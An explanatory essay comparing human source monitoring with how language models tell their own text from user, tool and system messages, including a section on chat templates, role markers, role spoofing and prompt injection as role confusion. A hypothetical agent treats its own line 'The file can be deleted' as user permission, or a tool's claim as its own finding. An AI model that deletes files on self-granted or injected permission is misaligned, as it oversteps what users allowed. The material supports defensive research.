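# Source monitoring in people and in language models: telling one's own words from supplied text

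## What is source monitoring, and what counts as a model's own text?

In the psychology of memory, source monitoring means deciding where a piece of information came from, such as whether one saw it, dreamt it, read it or heard it from a friend. For example, a driver halfway to work may be unable to tell whether she remembers locking the front door or only thinking about it. In *Did I turn off the gas?*, Brandt, Bergström and colleagues (2014) studied this kind of confusion in an experiment. They presented 15 adults with 160 everyday objects, one at a time, and told them either to do something with each object, such as open a book, or only to imagine doing it. Some minutes later, the participants saw photographs of the objects and had to say, for half of them, whether they had performed the action or imagined it. They usually answered correctly but made some mistakes.

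In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the term reality monitoring for the way people distinguish memories of their own thoughts and imaginings from memories of events they perceived. In the early 1990s Johnson and others made this part of a wider framework that covers any kind of source. According to Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, the framework's central claim is that a memory does not usually come with a label stating its origin, so people infer the origin from features such as the amount of perceptual detail in the memory.

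Researchers label borderline cases differently. In *Investigating the roles of medial prefrontal and superior temporal cortex*, Moseley, Mitrenga and colleagues (2018) distinguish internal source monitoring (did I say the word or imagine it?) from external source monitoring (did she say it or did he?). They reserve "reality monitoring" for distinguishing what one generated oneself from what came from the outside world. By their definitions the front door is an internal case, because locking the door and thinking of locking it are both the driver's own acts. Brandt and colleagues nevertheless call it reality monitoring. Moseley and colleagues' meaning of the term is the one that carries over to language models.

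People can make two kinds of error when judging whether a word was their own or came from outside. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, gave people familiar word pairs such as "bacon and eggs", some complete and some with the second word left for participants to fill in. Someone who filled in "eggs" and later reports having been given it makes an externalizing error, attributing their own product to an outside source. Someone who was given "eggs" and later claims to have filled it in makes an internalizing error. An externalizing bias is a tendency to make more externalizing errors.

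### How a conversation reaches a language model

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), called the context, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one token according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the model again. A 200-token reply takes 200 rounds, and from the second round on, the context includes the model's own output.

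A model trained for chat still only continues a sequence of tokens, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which makes a widely used library for running open models. If nothing in the sequence indicates that a reply should start, the model may continue the user's message. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) write in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that around 2020 a model asked "What is 1+1?" might respond with "What is 2+2?". People avoided this by typing "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts, which worked because the model had seen written dialogue in training. With ChatGPT in 2022, these typed names became markers that software inserts and users cannot change.

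Everything in a conversation goes into that one sequence: the operator's instructions, the user's questions, the results of tools and the model's earlier replies. Ye and colleagues point out that if someone deletes a turn from the sequence, the model has no record of the exchange, and if someone rewrites one of the model's earlier replies, it has only the new wording.

OpenAI's (2025) guide to harmony, the format of the open-weight gpt-oss models, gives a complete example with an agent, meaning a model that can call tools. The sequence begins with an opening marker, the word "system", a marker for the start of the content, the content itself (the model's identity, the date and the reasoning effort), and a closing marker. A "developer" message with the same markers follows immediately, containing an instruction to use a friendly tone and the definitions of three functions, one of which returns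 the current weather. A "user" message, marked in the same way, then contains the question "What is the weather like in SF?". The software adds another opening marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there.

The model first names a channel for its reasoning, writes that it needs the weather function and closes the message. It then opens a second message, addresses it to the function, fills in "San Francisco" and ends with a token that marks a tool call. The software then stops sampling, runs the function and appends the result (sunny, temperature 20) as a new message, with the function's name in place of "user" or "assistant". Finally, the software adds the opening of another assistant message and runs the model on the entire sequence, starting from the word "system".

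The chat template is the rule that turns a list of messages into such a sequence, and role markers are the tokens that indicate a message's role. Some of them are special tokens. In harmony, the marker that opens a message is a single vocabulary entry, number 200006. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that special tokens matter for security because only the template can put them into the input. If a user's message or a web page contains the same characters, the software splits them into several ordinary tokens, which look the same as the special token in print but are different inputs to the model. The role word ("user", "tool") is usually an ordinary token, and it marks the role because it comes right after a genuine opening marker.

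Going back to the last genuine opening marker and reading the word after it always identifies the source of a passage. Edelman and colleagues note that a two-layer network could do this. Trained models may not, because style and meaning also hint at who is speaking, and in ordinary conversations these hints agree with the markers, so a model could rely on them instead.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) states that the application always sets the role and the model never generates it. (OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concern other things.) In the harmony example, though, the model itself samples the opening marker and the word "assistant" for its second message, although the software still determines what goes into the next context.

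### One sentence in three roles

Suppose an agent is clearing out a shared folder, and the sentence "The file can be deleted" appears in its context. What the agent may do next depends on the role of the message containing that sentence.

If the sentence appears in a user message, it permits the agent to delete the file unless a higher-ranking instruction forbids it. If it appears in a tool message, such as the output of a disk-scanning program, it is evidence that nothing depends on the file. The agent can report or check that claim, but the output does not authorize a deletion, because the Model Spec gives tool messages no authority of their own. A user can give them some, for instance by asking the agent to follow the scanner's recommendations.

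If the sentence appears under the assistant role, it is a conclusion the agent has apparently already reached. The agent can build on it without repeating the work, but should drop it if new evidence contradicts it. The sentence still gives the agent no permission, because OpenAI's Model Spec gives assistant messages no authority, the same as tool messages. OpenAI's harmony guide differs slightly, ranking assistant text above tool text when instructions conflict, but neither document ranks assistant text above the user's.

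Role confusion occurs when a model treats text as if it came from a role other than the one the text was assigned. Terms from research on human memory fit some of these errors. An agent makes an externalizing error if it mistakes its own "The file can be deleted" for the user's statement, in effect giving itself permission. It makes an internalizing error if it takes the scanner's line for its own finding, and may then skip a check it would otherwise have run. Mistaking the scanner's line for the user's is an error of external source monitoring, like mixing up two speakers, because both sources are outside the agent.

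### Four senses of "own text"

So far "the model's own text" has meant text under the assistant role. The phrase has at least three other meanings: the tokens the model sampled in this conversation, text the same model wrote elsewhere, and text that fits what the model was about to say, whoever wrote it. Even in ordinary use, a passage can fit one of these meanings but not another.

Text in the assistant role may have been written by someone else rather than sampled from the model. OpenAI allows developers to send "assistant" messages that the model never generated. In a milder form, called prefilling, the developer writes the beginning of a reply and the model continues it. In Hugging Face's example, the user asks for an answer in JSON, a structured data format, and the developer starts the reply with an opening brace and the key "name", which the model might well have sampled itself but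 did not.

Because sampling involves chance, a model's reply can contain a word that the model sampled but that doesn't fit what it was about to write. If a model gives "archived" a probability of 0.02 at some point, for example, the software will still pick it about one time in fifty.

| Case | In the assistant role | Sampled in this conversation | Copied from the model's output elsewhere | Fits what the model was about to say |
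|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer prefills the start of a JSON reply | yes | no | no | probably |
| Developer inserts an invented, badly spelt earlier answer | yes | no | no | no |
| Software happens to pick a word with probability 0.02 | yes | yes | no | no |
| User pastes in a story the model wrote yesterday | no | no | yes | perhaps |
| A tool returns the very sentence the model would have written | no | no | no | yes |

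Experiments that seem to ask the same question can therefore measure different things. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, place the same text in an assistant, a user or a system message and compare how models handle it. They acknowledge that the model need not have generated the text, but argue that a deployed model's only record of what it wrote is its context, so the assigned role is the source it works with. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models whether they generated the earlier assistant messages or someone inserted them. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) tells the model that there is an even chance that researchers wrote the beginning of its reply, and asks for a verdict. Its instructions suggest looking for an abrupt change of style or an opening the model would not naturally have chosen.

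Those hints are about fit because the context doesn't record which tokens the model sampled. A token that the model sampled and the same token typed in by a developer have the same number in the vocabulary, and if everything before them is also identical, the model computes the same thing from both. The model therefore has only indirect evidence of whether it sampled a token, such as how well the token matches the prediction it had just made. In this respect it is in much the same position as a person with an unlabelled memory, although it does have a label for the text's role.

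Without further qualification, "own text" means text in the assistant role.

### Retrieving and rereading

Another, more basic difference between people and language models is that a person has to retrieve who said something from memory. Memory stores only some features of the original event, and only some of those come back minutes or years later. A person can get the source wrong because they were distracted at the time, have since forgotten the detail, or remember it but judge it badly.

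A model doesn't need to recall a conversation that is still in its context. Li and colleagues describe the context as a short-term store that holds every turn word for word and that the model rereads at every step. They compare it with a simplified scheme of human memory, but only as an aid to understanding. That caution seems right, but the difference between context and human memory is real. When a model attributes a sentence in its context to the wrong role, both the exact sentence and its role marker were available to it.

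The store is incomplete if the software removes text from it. The harmony guide tells developers to remove the model's earlier reasoning once it has given its final answer, but to keep it while a tool call is under way. OpenAI also notes that ChatGPT shortens conversations that are too long for the model to process in full. The model can then no longer read some of the text it sampled. Unlike a fading memory, the removed text leaves no blurred version behind, only whatever later messages repeat.

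If the words and the marker are both there, an error has to arise in what the model does with them, and researchers can look at that directly. As a model processes a sequence, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations, are the internal activity from which the model works out its next prediction. A linear probe is a simple classifier that someone trains to read one property off them. It multiplies each number in the list, *h*, by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

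*P*(property) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* holds the weights, *b* is the constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With more than two roles, the probe computes one total per role and converts the totals into probabilities that add up to 1.

Ye and colleagues trained a probe to identify, from a model's activations, which role's markers surrounded a token. For training text, they took hundreds of neutral snippets from the web, such as "Beginners BBQ Class!", and wrapped each one in every role's markers in turn. The wording was the same in every copy, so the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. If they had used real conversations, the probe would also have learned from the wording, because user messages tend to look like questions or requests.

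A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the role in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The model's later layers may not use this information. To test whether they do, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's answers change.

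## How do people work out where a memory came from?

Psychologists have learned about source monitoring mostly from people's mistakes. Johnson and Mitchell's *Source Monitoring* lists some that were found before the theory existed. In experiments from the 1950s and 1960s, people who had heard "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" sometimes remembered hearing "needle" as well. In 1973 Johnson and two colleagues had people listen to the sentence "The man dropped the delicate glass pitcher on the floor". Afterwards many remembered hearing that he broke it.

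The listeners had presumably thought of the needle, or of the broken glass, and later mistook the thought for something they had heard. Johnson and Raye's 1981 theory of reality monitoring explains how this can happen. Memories of perceived events usually contain more sensory detail and more information about time and place, while memories of thoughts usually contain more traces of the mental work that produced them, which psychologists call records of cognitive operations. But some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so a person who judges by vividness will sometimes be wrong.

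In 1993 Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay extended this account in an article also called *Source Monitoring*. Their source-monitoring framework covers external and internal source monitoring as well as reality monitoring, and the useful evidence differs from case to case. Remembering the pitch of the voice helps someone work out whether Ann or Ben said something. Remembering how much mental effort it took probably doesn't help, because listening to either of them took about the same effort.

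People infer the source of a memory from its features, which Garrison and colleagues sort into context (where and when), sensory detail (a colour, the pitch of a voice), meaning and emotion, and records of cognitive operations. For example, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that she heard it on the radio.

Johnson and Raye proposed that people either combine the features, giving some more weight than others, or compare the memory with what memories from each source are usually like. For reality monitoring, the weighted version might look like this:

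evidence for an outside source = *a* × (sensory detail) + *b* × (detail of time and place) − *c* × (record of mental effort)

The person answers "it came from outside" if the total exceeds a threshold. This equation is only an illustration. The framework gives no values for the weights or the threshold, and both can change with a person's goals and beliefs. Someone in a hurry, for instance, may accept very little sensory detail as enough.

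Garrison and colleagues describe a 1988 experiment by Johnson and others that changed one of these features directly. People heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. Later, they were more likely to claim they had heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice rather than their own.

### A quick judgment and a slower one

People usually judge a memory's source quickly, without noticing they are doing it. The framework calls this heuristic processing. They can also reason about the source deliberately, which it calls systematic processing. Johnson and Mitchell illustrate the difference with a memory of Frank talking to Paul at a party.

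Suppose a guest can picture the two men by the window and hear Frank's laugh, and doesn't remember making the scene up. Because the memory has plenty of sensory detail and no sign of mental effort, she takes it for something she saw. If the party has only come up in small talk, she probably won't check any further.

Now suppose a lawyer asks her whether the two men met that night. A mistake could have serious consequences, so she tries to remember more, and she recalls that Frank was out of town that weekend. The picture in her mind is as vivid as before, but it can't be a memory of that party. It may come from a different party, or from a story she pictured while a friend was telling it. She might also look for evidence outside her memory, such as Frank's train ticket.

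The slower route depends on memory too, and it fails if she has the wrong weekend in mind. It also takes time and attention. People make more source errors when they have to answer fast or do something else at the same time. Earhart and Roberts (2014), in *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring*, suggest that young children may not yet be able to coordinate the steps of systematic reasoning. On many source-monitoring tasks, children do worse than adults until about age ten.

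### Do memories carry a source label?

The core idea of the source monitoring framework, as Lindsay (1994) puts it in *Memory Source Monitoring and Eyewitness Testimony*, is that when remembering, "people name things that went unnamed during the event itself". For example, a party guest works out that she saw a scene when someone asks her about it, because she did not label it as something she saw at the time.

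John Anderson and Gordon Bower had proposed something closer to a label in 1972. Their theory concerns experiments in which people study lists of words and later judge whether a word was on a particular list. They revised it in *A propositional theory of recognition memory* (1974). Each time a person studies a word, memory gains a list marker, a new element that stands for that one occurrence and connects the word's meaning to facts about the occasion. One of those facts might be "In the context of List N, I studied *dog*". Others might be that the person's stomach was gurgling, or that she thought of a dog chasing a cat.

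At the test, the person recalls the marker linked to the word, then the list linked to that marker. If all the connections are intact, the answer is certain and she has no evidence to weigh. In this respect the list marker resembles the role marker in a chat format, except that a person may fail to form some of its connections or to retrieve them later.

In Anderson and Bower's theory, a person who lacks the connection to List N may still remember the gurgling stomach. If she also knows that her stomach gurgled all through List N, she can infer that "dog" was on it, though with less confidence than the connection would have given her. Both theories therefore include inference, but they differ on how often a stored statement of the source makes inference unnecessary. Anderson and Bower treat this as normal when learning has gone well, whereas Johnson and Mitchell write that a memory "typically"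 has no single feature that specifies its source.

The experiment with the speaker's voice favours the view that people infer where a memory came from. If they had stored the marker "I imagined this word" and simply looked it up, it should not have mattered whose voice they imagined. The voice may have mattered only for words whose marker was incomplete, but even then people would be inferring the source in the cases where they go wrong.

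Evidence from correct answers is harder to interpret. In *The role of recollection and partial information in source monitoring*, Hicks, Marsh and Ritschel asked people after each source judgment whether they remembered details of the event or just knew the answer. People gave "know" responses for many correct judgments, and the researchers concluded that vague, partial information can be enough to identify a source. Anderson and Bower had already explained such reports differently. In their theory, a person who "just knows" that a word was on the list has retrieved only the statement that it was on the list. The "know" responses fit both explanations equally well.

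Researchers have also measured how soon people can recognize an item and how soon they can identify its source. Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*, review experiments that forced people to answer after delays of different lengths. In 1994 Johnson and colleagues found that people could tell an old item from a new one before they could tell whether they had seen or imagined it. Later analyses of the same data cast doubt on this finding, but an experiment with more delays again found that people could recognize an item before they could identify its source.

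Tanyas and colleagues ran an experiment in which some participants judged the source of each word straight after recognizing it and others did so in a separate block. They estimated how fast information built up during each decision and found no reliable difference between the two arrangements. The experiment therefore gave no evidence that people begin retrieving the source while still deciding whether the word is old. The delay in retrieving the source fits the view that people infer it from details that take time to retrieve. It also fits the view that people first reach a marker and then follow its connections, so timing alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

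There is good evidence that people infer the source of a memory when they get the source wrong. This evidence does not rule out that some correct answers come from a stored statement, such as "Ann told me this", that a person made a point of remembering.

### Words supplied and words filled in

If people infer sources from features, they should make more mistakes when what they produced resembles what they perceived. Garrison and colleagues tested this with the word pairs described earlier, such as "bacon and eggs". Their 45 participants, native English speakers aged 18 to 35, saw or heard 24 pairs in each of eight blocks. After each pair, they said the whole pair, aloud in some blocks and silently in others, so they spoke or thought the supplied words as well as the ones they had filled in.

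After every block, participants saw or heard the first words of the 24 pairs, mixed with 12 new words. For each one, they judged whether the word that went with it was "perceived", "imagined" (they had filled it in) or "new". Garrison and colleagues measured source accuracy as the share of correctly recognized words that a participant also assigned to the right source.

Accuracy was higher for pairs that participants had spoken than for pairs they had only thought. For supplied words, accuracy did not differ reliably between pairs participants had seen and pairs they had heard. For words they had filled in, accuracy was about 1.1 standard deviations lower when they had heard the pair. Garrison and colleagues had expected hearing to be harder, because the inner voice people use to complete a pair is more like a heard voice than like print. The difference has no obvious explanation if people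 simply look up a stored record of having filled in the word.

But weaker memory may explain part of it, because participants also recognized fewer of the filled-in words after hearing the pairs. Corrected for false alarms, recognition was 90.8 percent for heard pairs and 94.2 percent for seen pairs when participants spoke aloud. When they spoke silently, it was 83.9 percent for heard pairs and 90.4 percent for seen pairs.

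Participants also showed an externalizing bias. Neither speaking nor whether they saw or heard the material reliably changed it. The main analysis excluded 12 of the 45 participants because they made no errors in at least one condition, but the bias remained when Garrison and colleagues included everyone.

The size of the bias depends on how errors are counted. For each kind of word, Garrison and colleagues divided the number of wrong-source answers by the number of all errors, including those where a participant called an old word new. Participants forgot more of the supplied words than of the words they had filled in, which alone makes the two shares differ. Suppose a participant gives the wrong source for four words of each kind, and also forgets twelve supplied words and six filled-in ones. Her share of internalizing errors is 4 out of 16, or 25 percent, and her share of externalizing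 errors is 4 out of 10, or 40 percent, although she confused the source equally often in both directions.

Other experiments differ on which error is more common. In one task in *Testing continuum models of psychosis*, participants were more likely to attribute their own spoken word pairs to the experimenter than to attribute the experimenter's to themselves. A far larger study, *Correlates of Hallucinatory Experiences in the General Population* (2021), found the opposite in 1,375 people who had heard some words and imagined others. On average, they judged 6.26 heard words to be imagined and 4.04 imagined words to be heard. These are plain counts, which forgetting affects differently, and the task was different too. Still, the result makes it hard to treat the externalizing bias as a general fact about human memory.

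### "It had to be you"

One explanation for the externalizing bias, where it does occur, is what Johnson, Raye and their colleagues in 1981 called the "it had to be you" effect. The idea is roughly that people assume they would remember coming up with a word themselves, so if they don't remember doing so, they conclude that it came from the other person.

The first step is a belief about one's own memory, and it is sometimes false. The effect is clearest when a new word feels familiar by mistake. The person finds no record of having produced it, since she never did, and concludes that someone else must have said it. She makes an externalizing error by the same reasoning when she did produce the word but the effort left little trace. This is plausible in Garrison and colleagues' task, because completing "bacon and ..." takes little effort. Garrison and colleagues also cite earlier experiments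 in which people judged sources more accurately when producing the word or image had taken more mental work.

A person may also make too many externalizing errors because they accept a little sensory detail as proof of an outside source. In another account, the brain predicts the sensory results of a person's own actions and compares those predictions with the sensory input that arrives. If this comparison fails, something the person produced can seem to come from outside. This idea has been influential in research on hallucinations. Garrison and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether the cause is poor records of mental effort or a fault in this kind of self-monitoring.

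People could also reason in the opposite direction. Someone who expects to remember a voice for every word she heard will conclude, when no voice comes to mind, that she must have imagined the word. This reasoning would produce the pattern in the 1,375-person study, though nobody has shown that it did.

### What brain imaging adds

Imaging studies look for brain regions whose activity differs between remembering something one generated and remembering something one perceived. Many have reported this difference in the anterior medial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the middle of the forehead. But several of these studies examined only that region, so they could not have found an effect elsewhere.

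Lavallé, Brunelin and colleagues (2023), in *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*, therefore combined only studies that had searched the whole brain. They found nine, with 172 healthy participants in total. This kind of analysis tests a very large number of locations, some of which will show a difference by chance, so researchers usually apply a correction. The prefrontal region and part of the cerebellum were more active for self-generated items, but neither result remained significant after correction. The only result that did was lower activity around the connections of the anterior thalamus, which nobody has yet explained well.

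Lavallé and colleagues attribute the small number of results that survived correction to the small number of studies. They also analyzed 12 studies in which people judged whether a movement or sound was their own as it happened. The same part of the cerebellum appeared in both analyses. It survived correction in the second, but the overlap between the two analyses did not. The researchers suggest that a signal the brain produces during one's own actions may leave a trace in memory, which would be one physical form of a record of cognitive operations.

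Changing a brain region's activity is a stronger test than imaging of whether people use that region. Moseley and colleagues passed a weak electric current through the scalp over prefrontal and temporal regions, during learning in one experiment and during the test in another, with 36 people in each. Neither experiment changed reality monitoring. An earlier study they discuss applied current near the temporal region throughout the task. Its participants mistook more imagined words for heard ones, but their internal source monitoring stayed the same. Because these results are mixed, the imaging evidence that the prefrontal cortex plays a role is only tentative. Imaging also does little to show whether memories carry source labels, because a region could be more active while a person weighs up features or while she looks up a stored source.

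### Can the framework fit any result?

A theory with many features, adjustable weights and a movable threshold can explain many findings after the fact. For example, before reporting the results of their comparison of speaking and thinking, Garrison and colleagues offered an explanation for either outcome. If speaking made source judgments worse, it would be because participants had spoken both kinds of word, which made the memories more alike. If speaking improved the judgments, it must have added something different to the memories of each kind. Speaking did improve them, and Garrison and colleagues then proposed that planning to say a word is more complex when one has just thought of it oneself. That may be true, but the experiment did not test the framework, because either result would have fit it.

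Garrison and colleagues compared seeing with hearing and predicted lower accuracy after hearing. The opposite result would have counted against their account. The prediction held for the words participants had filled in but not for the supplied words, so the results partly support the account.

Earhart and Roberts tested a similar prediction with 263 children aged four to eight, who watched a live science demonstration and, on a laptop, a story about the human body. Four to seven days later, they asked half of the children about one source at a time and the other half about both together. If people judge a source by comparing how well a memory fits each candidate, asking about both together should help. It helped the children aged four to six but made no difference to those aged seven and eight. Perhaps the older children compared the sources without prompting. Earhart and Roberts had noted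 that children questioned about one source at a time would need to do this, but their experiment did not test whether the older ones did.

The framework can be tested when researchers say in advance which feature they are changing and which way accuracy should move. It is much weaker on the direction of errors, because "it had to be you" explains one pattern and the opposite reasoning explains the reverse. Predicting the direction requires knowing beforehand what participants expect to remember about each source, which the framework does not specify. Johnson and Mitchell describe its ideas modestly, as a way to "help organize and understand diverse findings and guide additional research".

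## Why do people confuse who said what in conversation?

People confuse who said what in conversation because their memories of what different speakers said are often similar. Suppose three friends are planning a holiday. One suggests Lisbon, another says they could fly on Thursday, and the third adds that Thursday would be cheaper. A week later they all remember the plan, but nobody is sure who thought of Thursday. They heard all the suggestions in the same room within a minute or so, and each suggestion built on the one before. They were also working out what to say while the others talked, which left less attention for noting who was speaking.

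In *Who Said What?*, Hanway, Akehurst and colleagues (2024) measured how well listeners remember which speaker said what when everyone describes the same event. They asked 102 people to play a police interviewer and watch recordings of five witnesses to an assault in a nightclub. Each witness gave four details that the others mentioned only in general terms. For example, one called the club "Clouds", while the other four said only that they had gone to a nightclub. Half of the participants only watched, while the rest also wrote down follow-up questions during each account, much as a real interviewer has to plan the next question while listening.

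After five minutes of number puzzles, everyone answered 20 multiple-choice questions about the details and said which witness had provided each one. Those who had only watched got 83 percent of the details right, and those who had written questions got 77 percent. The watchers named the right witness for 43 percent of the details and the question writers for 40 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Guessing among the five witnesses would give 20 percent.

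Planning questions made people remember less of what the witnesses said, but did not reliably make them worse at remembering who said it. Both groups were poor at that, perhaps because the witnesses were all women of similar age telling overlapping stories. The participants also never spoke to the witnesses. Distraction does seem to matter when people have to separate their own contributions from someone else's. Macrae, Bodenhausen and Calvini found in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* (1999) that it affected how often people mistook other people's responses for their own.

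### Remembering whom one told

Speakers also need to remember whom they have told something, or they will tell the same friend the same story twice. In *Destination Memory* (2009), Gopie and MacLeod compared this ability with listeners' memory for who told them something. Thirty students read 50 facts and told each one to a photograph of a different famous person. Another 30 saw each photograph, then read a fact as if that person were telling it to them.

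In the test, participants saw faces paired with facts and judged whether each pair had appeared together before. Gopie and MacLeod scored them by subtracting the proportion of false pairs they accepted from the proportion of true pairs. Students who had received the facts averaged 0.60 and those who had told them averaged 0.44, although both groups recognized the facts themselves about equally well.

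Gopie and MacLeod propose that speakers attend to themselves and to what they are saying, which leaves less attention for connecting the words with the listener. They tested this in two further experiments. In one, students scored 0.21 when they told the faces facts about themselves, such as their zodiac sign, and 0.45 when they told impersonal facts. In the other, students scored 0.50 when they said the famous person's name before telling the fact, and 0.36 when they did not.

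The experiment with names is the better evidence, because the two groups otherwise did the same thing. In the first experiment, the tellers saw the fact before the face and the receivers saw the face before the fact. The tellers also recognized fewer of the faces, so they may have had difficulty partly because they had barely looked at the faces. In the experiment with personal facts, the test showed only the opening words of each fact ("My zodiac sign is"), which could have made the test harder. Nobody in these experiments talked to a person who could answer.

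### Taking over other people's ideas

In unintended plagiarism, also called cryptomnesia, a person mistakes someone else's idea for her own. Someone who forgets whom she told a story, by contrast, still knows that she told it. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy introduced the standard experiment on cryptomnesia in 1989. People in a group take turns producing ideas, such as names of fruits. Later, each person tries to recall only the ideas she produced herself, and then to produce new ones that nobody in the group has mentioned.

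According to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018), Brown and Murphy's participants mistook other people's ideas for their own in 3 to 9 percent of cases. The rate depends on the task. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), Marsh and Bower had people take turns with a computer partner to find words in puzzles, and reported substantially more plagiarism than Brown and Murphy had found.

A person who lists someone else's idea as her own at the recall stage makes an internalizing error. Errors at the final stage, when people offer new ideas, are harder to classify. Someone who offers "mango" as a new idea may have forgotten that anyone said it, in which case she has failed to recognize an old word rather than confused two speakers. She may also be repeating her own earlier answer.

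The recall stage also has a weakness, because Brown and Murphy required people to recall as many ideas as they had originally produced. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) point out in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* that a participant who has run out of her own ideas might fill the remaining spaces with ideas she knows are someone else's. Later researchers therefore often let people leave spaces blank, but people still plagiarize.

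People are much more likely to claim someone else's idea as their own if they have worked on it. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, had groups of four think of unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. Immediately afterwards, participants thought of three improvements to some of the ideas, pictured others, and did nothing further with the rest.

A week later, participants tried to recall their own original ideas. Each treatment had covered twelve ideas from other members of the group. On average, participants claimed as their own 0.26 of the twelve ideas they had left alone, 0.50 of the twelve they had pictured and about 1.4 of the twelve they had improved. Improving ideas clearly increased plagiarism, but the difference between picturing them and leaving them alone was not reliable. A second experiment, in which students suggested ways to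 improve their university and city, gave a similar result.

Perfect and Stark explain this using records of cognitive operations, the traces of mental work discussed earlier. Improving an idea takes the same kind of mental effort as coming up with it, so a person who later remembers working on the idea may conclude that it was hers. Picturing an idea mostly adds visual detail, which gives her little reason to think she came up with it.

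They also tested whether people claim ideas they have improved because they tailor them to their own lives, which makes the ideas seem personal. Participants had to make some ideas more useful to themselves and others more useful to someone over 65. Whom the improvement was for made no difference to plagiarism. People constantly improve one another's suggestions in ordinary conversation, so the friend who worked out the details of the Thursday flight may well remember it as her idea.

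### Giving ideas away

Brown and Murphy could only detect errors in one direction, because they never asked people to recall what someone else had said. Hollins and colleagues added that task. In one of their experiments, pairs of people took turns naming members of eight categories, such as sports or kitchen utensils. A day later and again after a week, half the participants tried to recall their own words and the other half tried to recall their partner's.

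After a day, 5.7 percent of the words that people listed as their own were really their partner's, while 16.3 percent of the words they listed as their partner's were their own. After a week, the figures were 13.4 and 30.6 percent. By this measure, people attributed their own words to their partner (the externalizing error) more than twice as often as they made the opposite error.

The difference mostly disappears if one counts errors by who originally said the word. In a follow-up experiment, participants recalled words from both people and wrote them in separate columns. After a week, they put 17 percent of their own recalled words and 22 percent of their partner's in the wrong column, a difference that was not reliable. The two ways of counting give different results because people remember words they produced better than words they heard. Their own words therefore come to mind more often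 whichever list they are trying to write, and they have fewer of their partner's words to put in the partner's list. A larger share of that list is then wrong even if they confuse both kinds of word equally often.

Another experiment separated the words that came to mind from the words people accepted. Participants wrote down every word they thought of and marked the ones they attributed to the person they had been asked about. The table gives the average number of words from the wrong person.

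| Task | Delay | Came to mind | Accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall own words | One day | 35.0 | 2.8 |
| Recall partner's words | One day | 42.7 | 5.7 |
| Recall own words | One week | 28.6 | 8.3 |
| Recall partner's words | One week | 39.7 | 12.2 |

People thought of many wrong words but rejected most of them. After a week, they thought of fewer wrong words but accepted more of them. Source errors therefore rose over the week because people checked less well, not because more of the other person's words came to mind.

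People also mistake their own actions for someone else's, and someone else's for their own. Lange, Hollins and Bach (2017), in *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall*, had people take turns with a partner to form letters and other shapes with their bodies. The next day, people who re-enacted their own movements included an average of 8.3 of their partner's, and people who re-enacted their partner's included an average of 7.7 of their own. Some of these may have been new movements that happened to match earlier ones. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the theory that people claim actions they have watched because the brain rehearses them as if performing them. That theory explains why someone would claim another person's movement, but not why she would attribute her own to someone else.

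### Remembering together

People often discuss an event with someone else who was there, and one person's mistakes can then turn up in the other's account. Psychologists call this memory conformity. In 2003 Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan showed pairs of people a video of a crime. The partners believed they had seen the same video, but each had seen a version with details missing from the other's. Some pairs then discussed it, and afterwards everyone recalled the event alone. Of those who had discussed it, 71 percent reported something they had learned only from their partner.

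In 2001, Henry Roediger, Michelle Meade and Erik Bergman called a similar effect the social contagion of memory. In their experiment, each participant looked at six household scenes with someone who posed as another participant but worked for the researchers. The two took turns recalling objects, and the researchers' helper named some that had not been there. Participants later falsely recalled these objects more often than people who had not heard them suggested. The effect was stronger when participants had seen the scenes for 15 seconds instead of 60, and when the invented object was one people would expect in such a room.

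A witness may repeat her partner's detail without any change in her own memory. She may be agreeing to avoid an argument. Most of that pressure is gone when she recalls the event alone, but she may still report the detail because she trusts her partner, even though she knows she never saw it. In that case she remembers who said what, and is answering the question "what happened?" with the best information she has.

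To find out whether a participant has confused the sources, researchers can ask whether she saw a detail or heard about it, or warn her that her partner made mistakes and tell her to report only what she saw. Meade and Roediger tried such warnings in 2002, and people still reported some of the invented objects. It is more likely that they had lost track of where the objects came from than that they were going along with their partners, because they had every reason to leave the objects out. This would be a confusion between two outside sources, something seen and something heard, and so not an internalizing error. It also doesn't mean that the conversation erased a memory, since a participant who never noticed what was on the kitchen counter had no memory of it to overwrite.

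### Giving a remark to the speaker it suits

When people cannot remember who said something, they often choose the person most likely to have said it. Suppose someone has dinner with a doctor and a lawyer and later remembers ten remarks about medicine, but not who made them. If the doctor made nine of them and the lawyer made one, attributing all ten to the doctor gives nine correct answers and one error.

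In two experiments published in 2000, psychologists tested how expectations affect people's judgments of where information came from. Each experiment used a different area of everyday knowledge. Each of two sources presented some items that people would expect from it and some that were more typical of the other source. Participants later decided whether each item had come from one source, the other or neither. They identified the source better when the item was one they would expect from it. A statistical model that separates remembering from guessing indicated that people who did not remember the source guessed the expected one.

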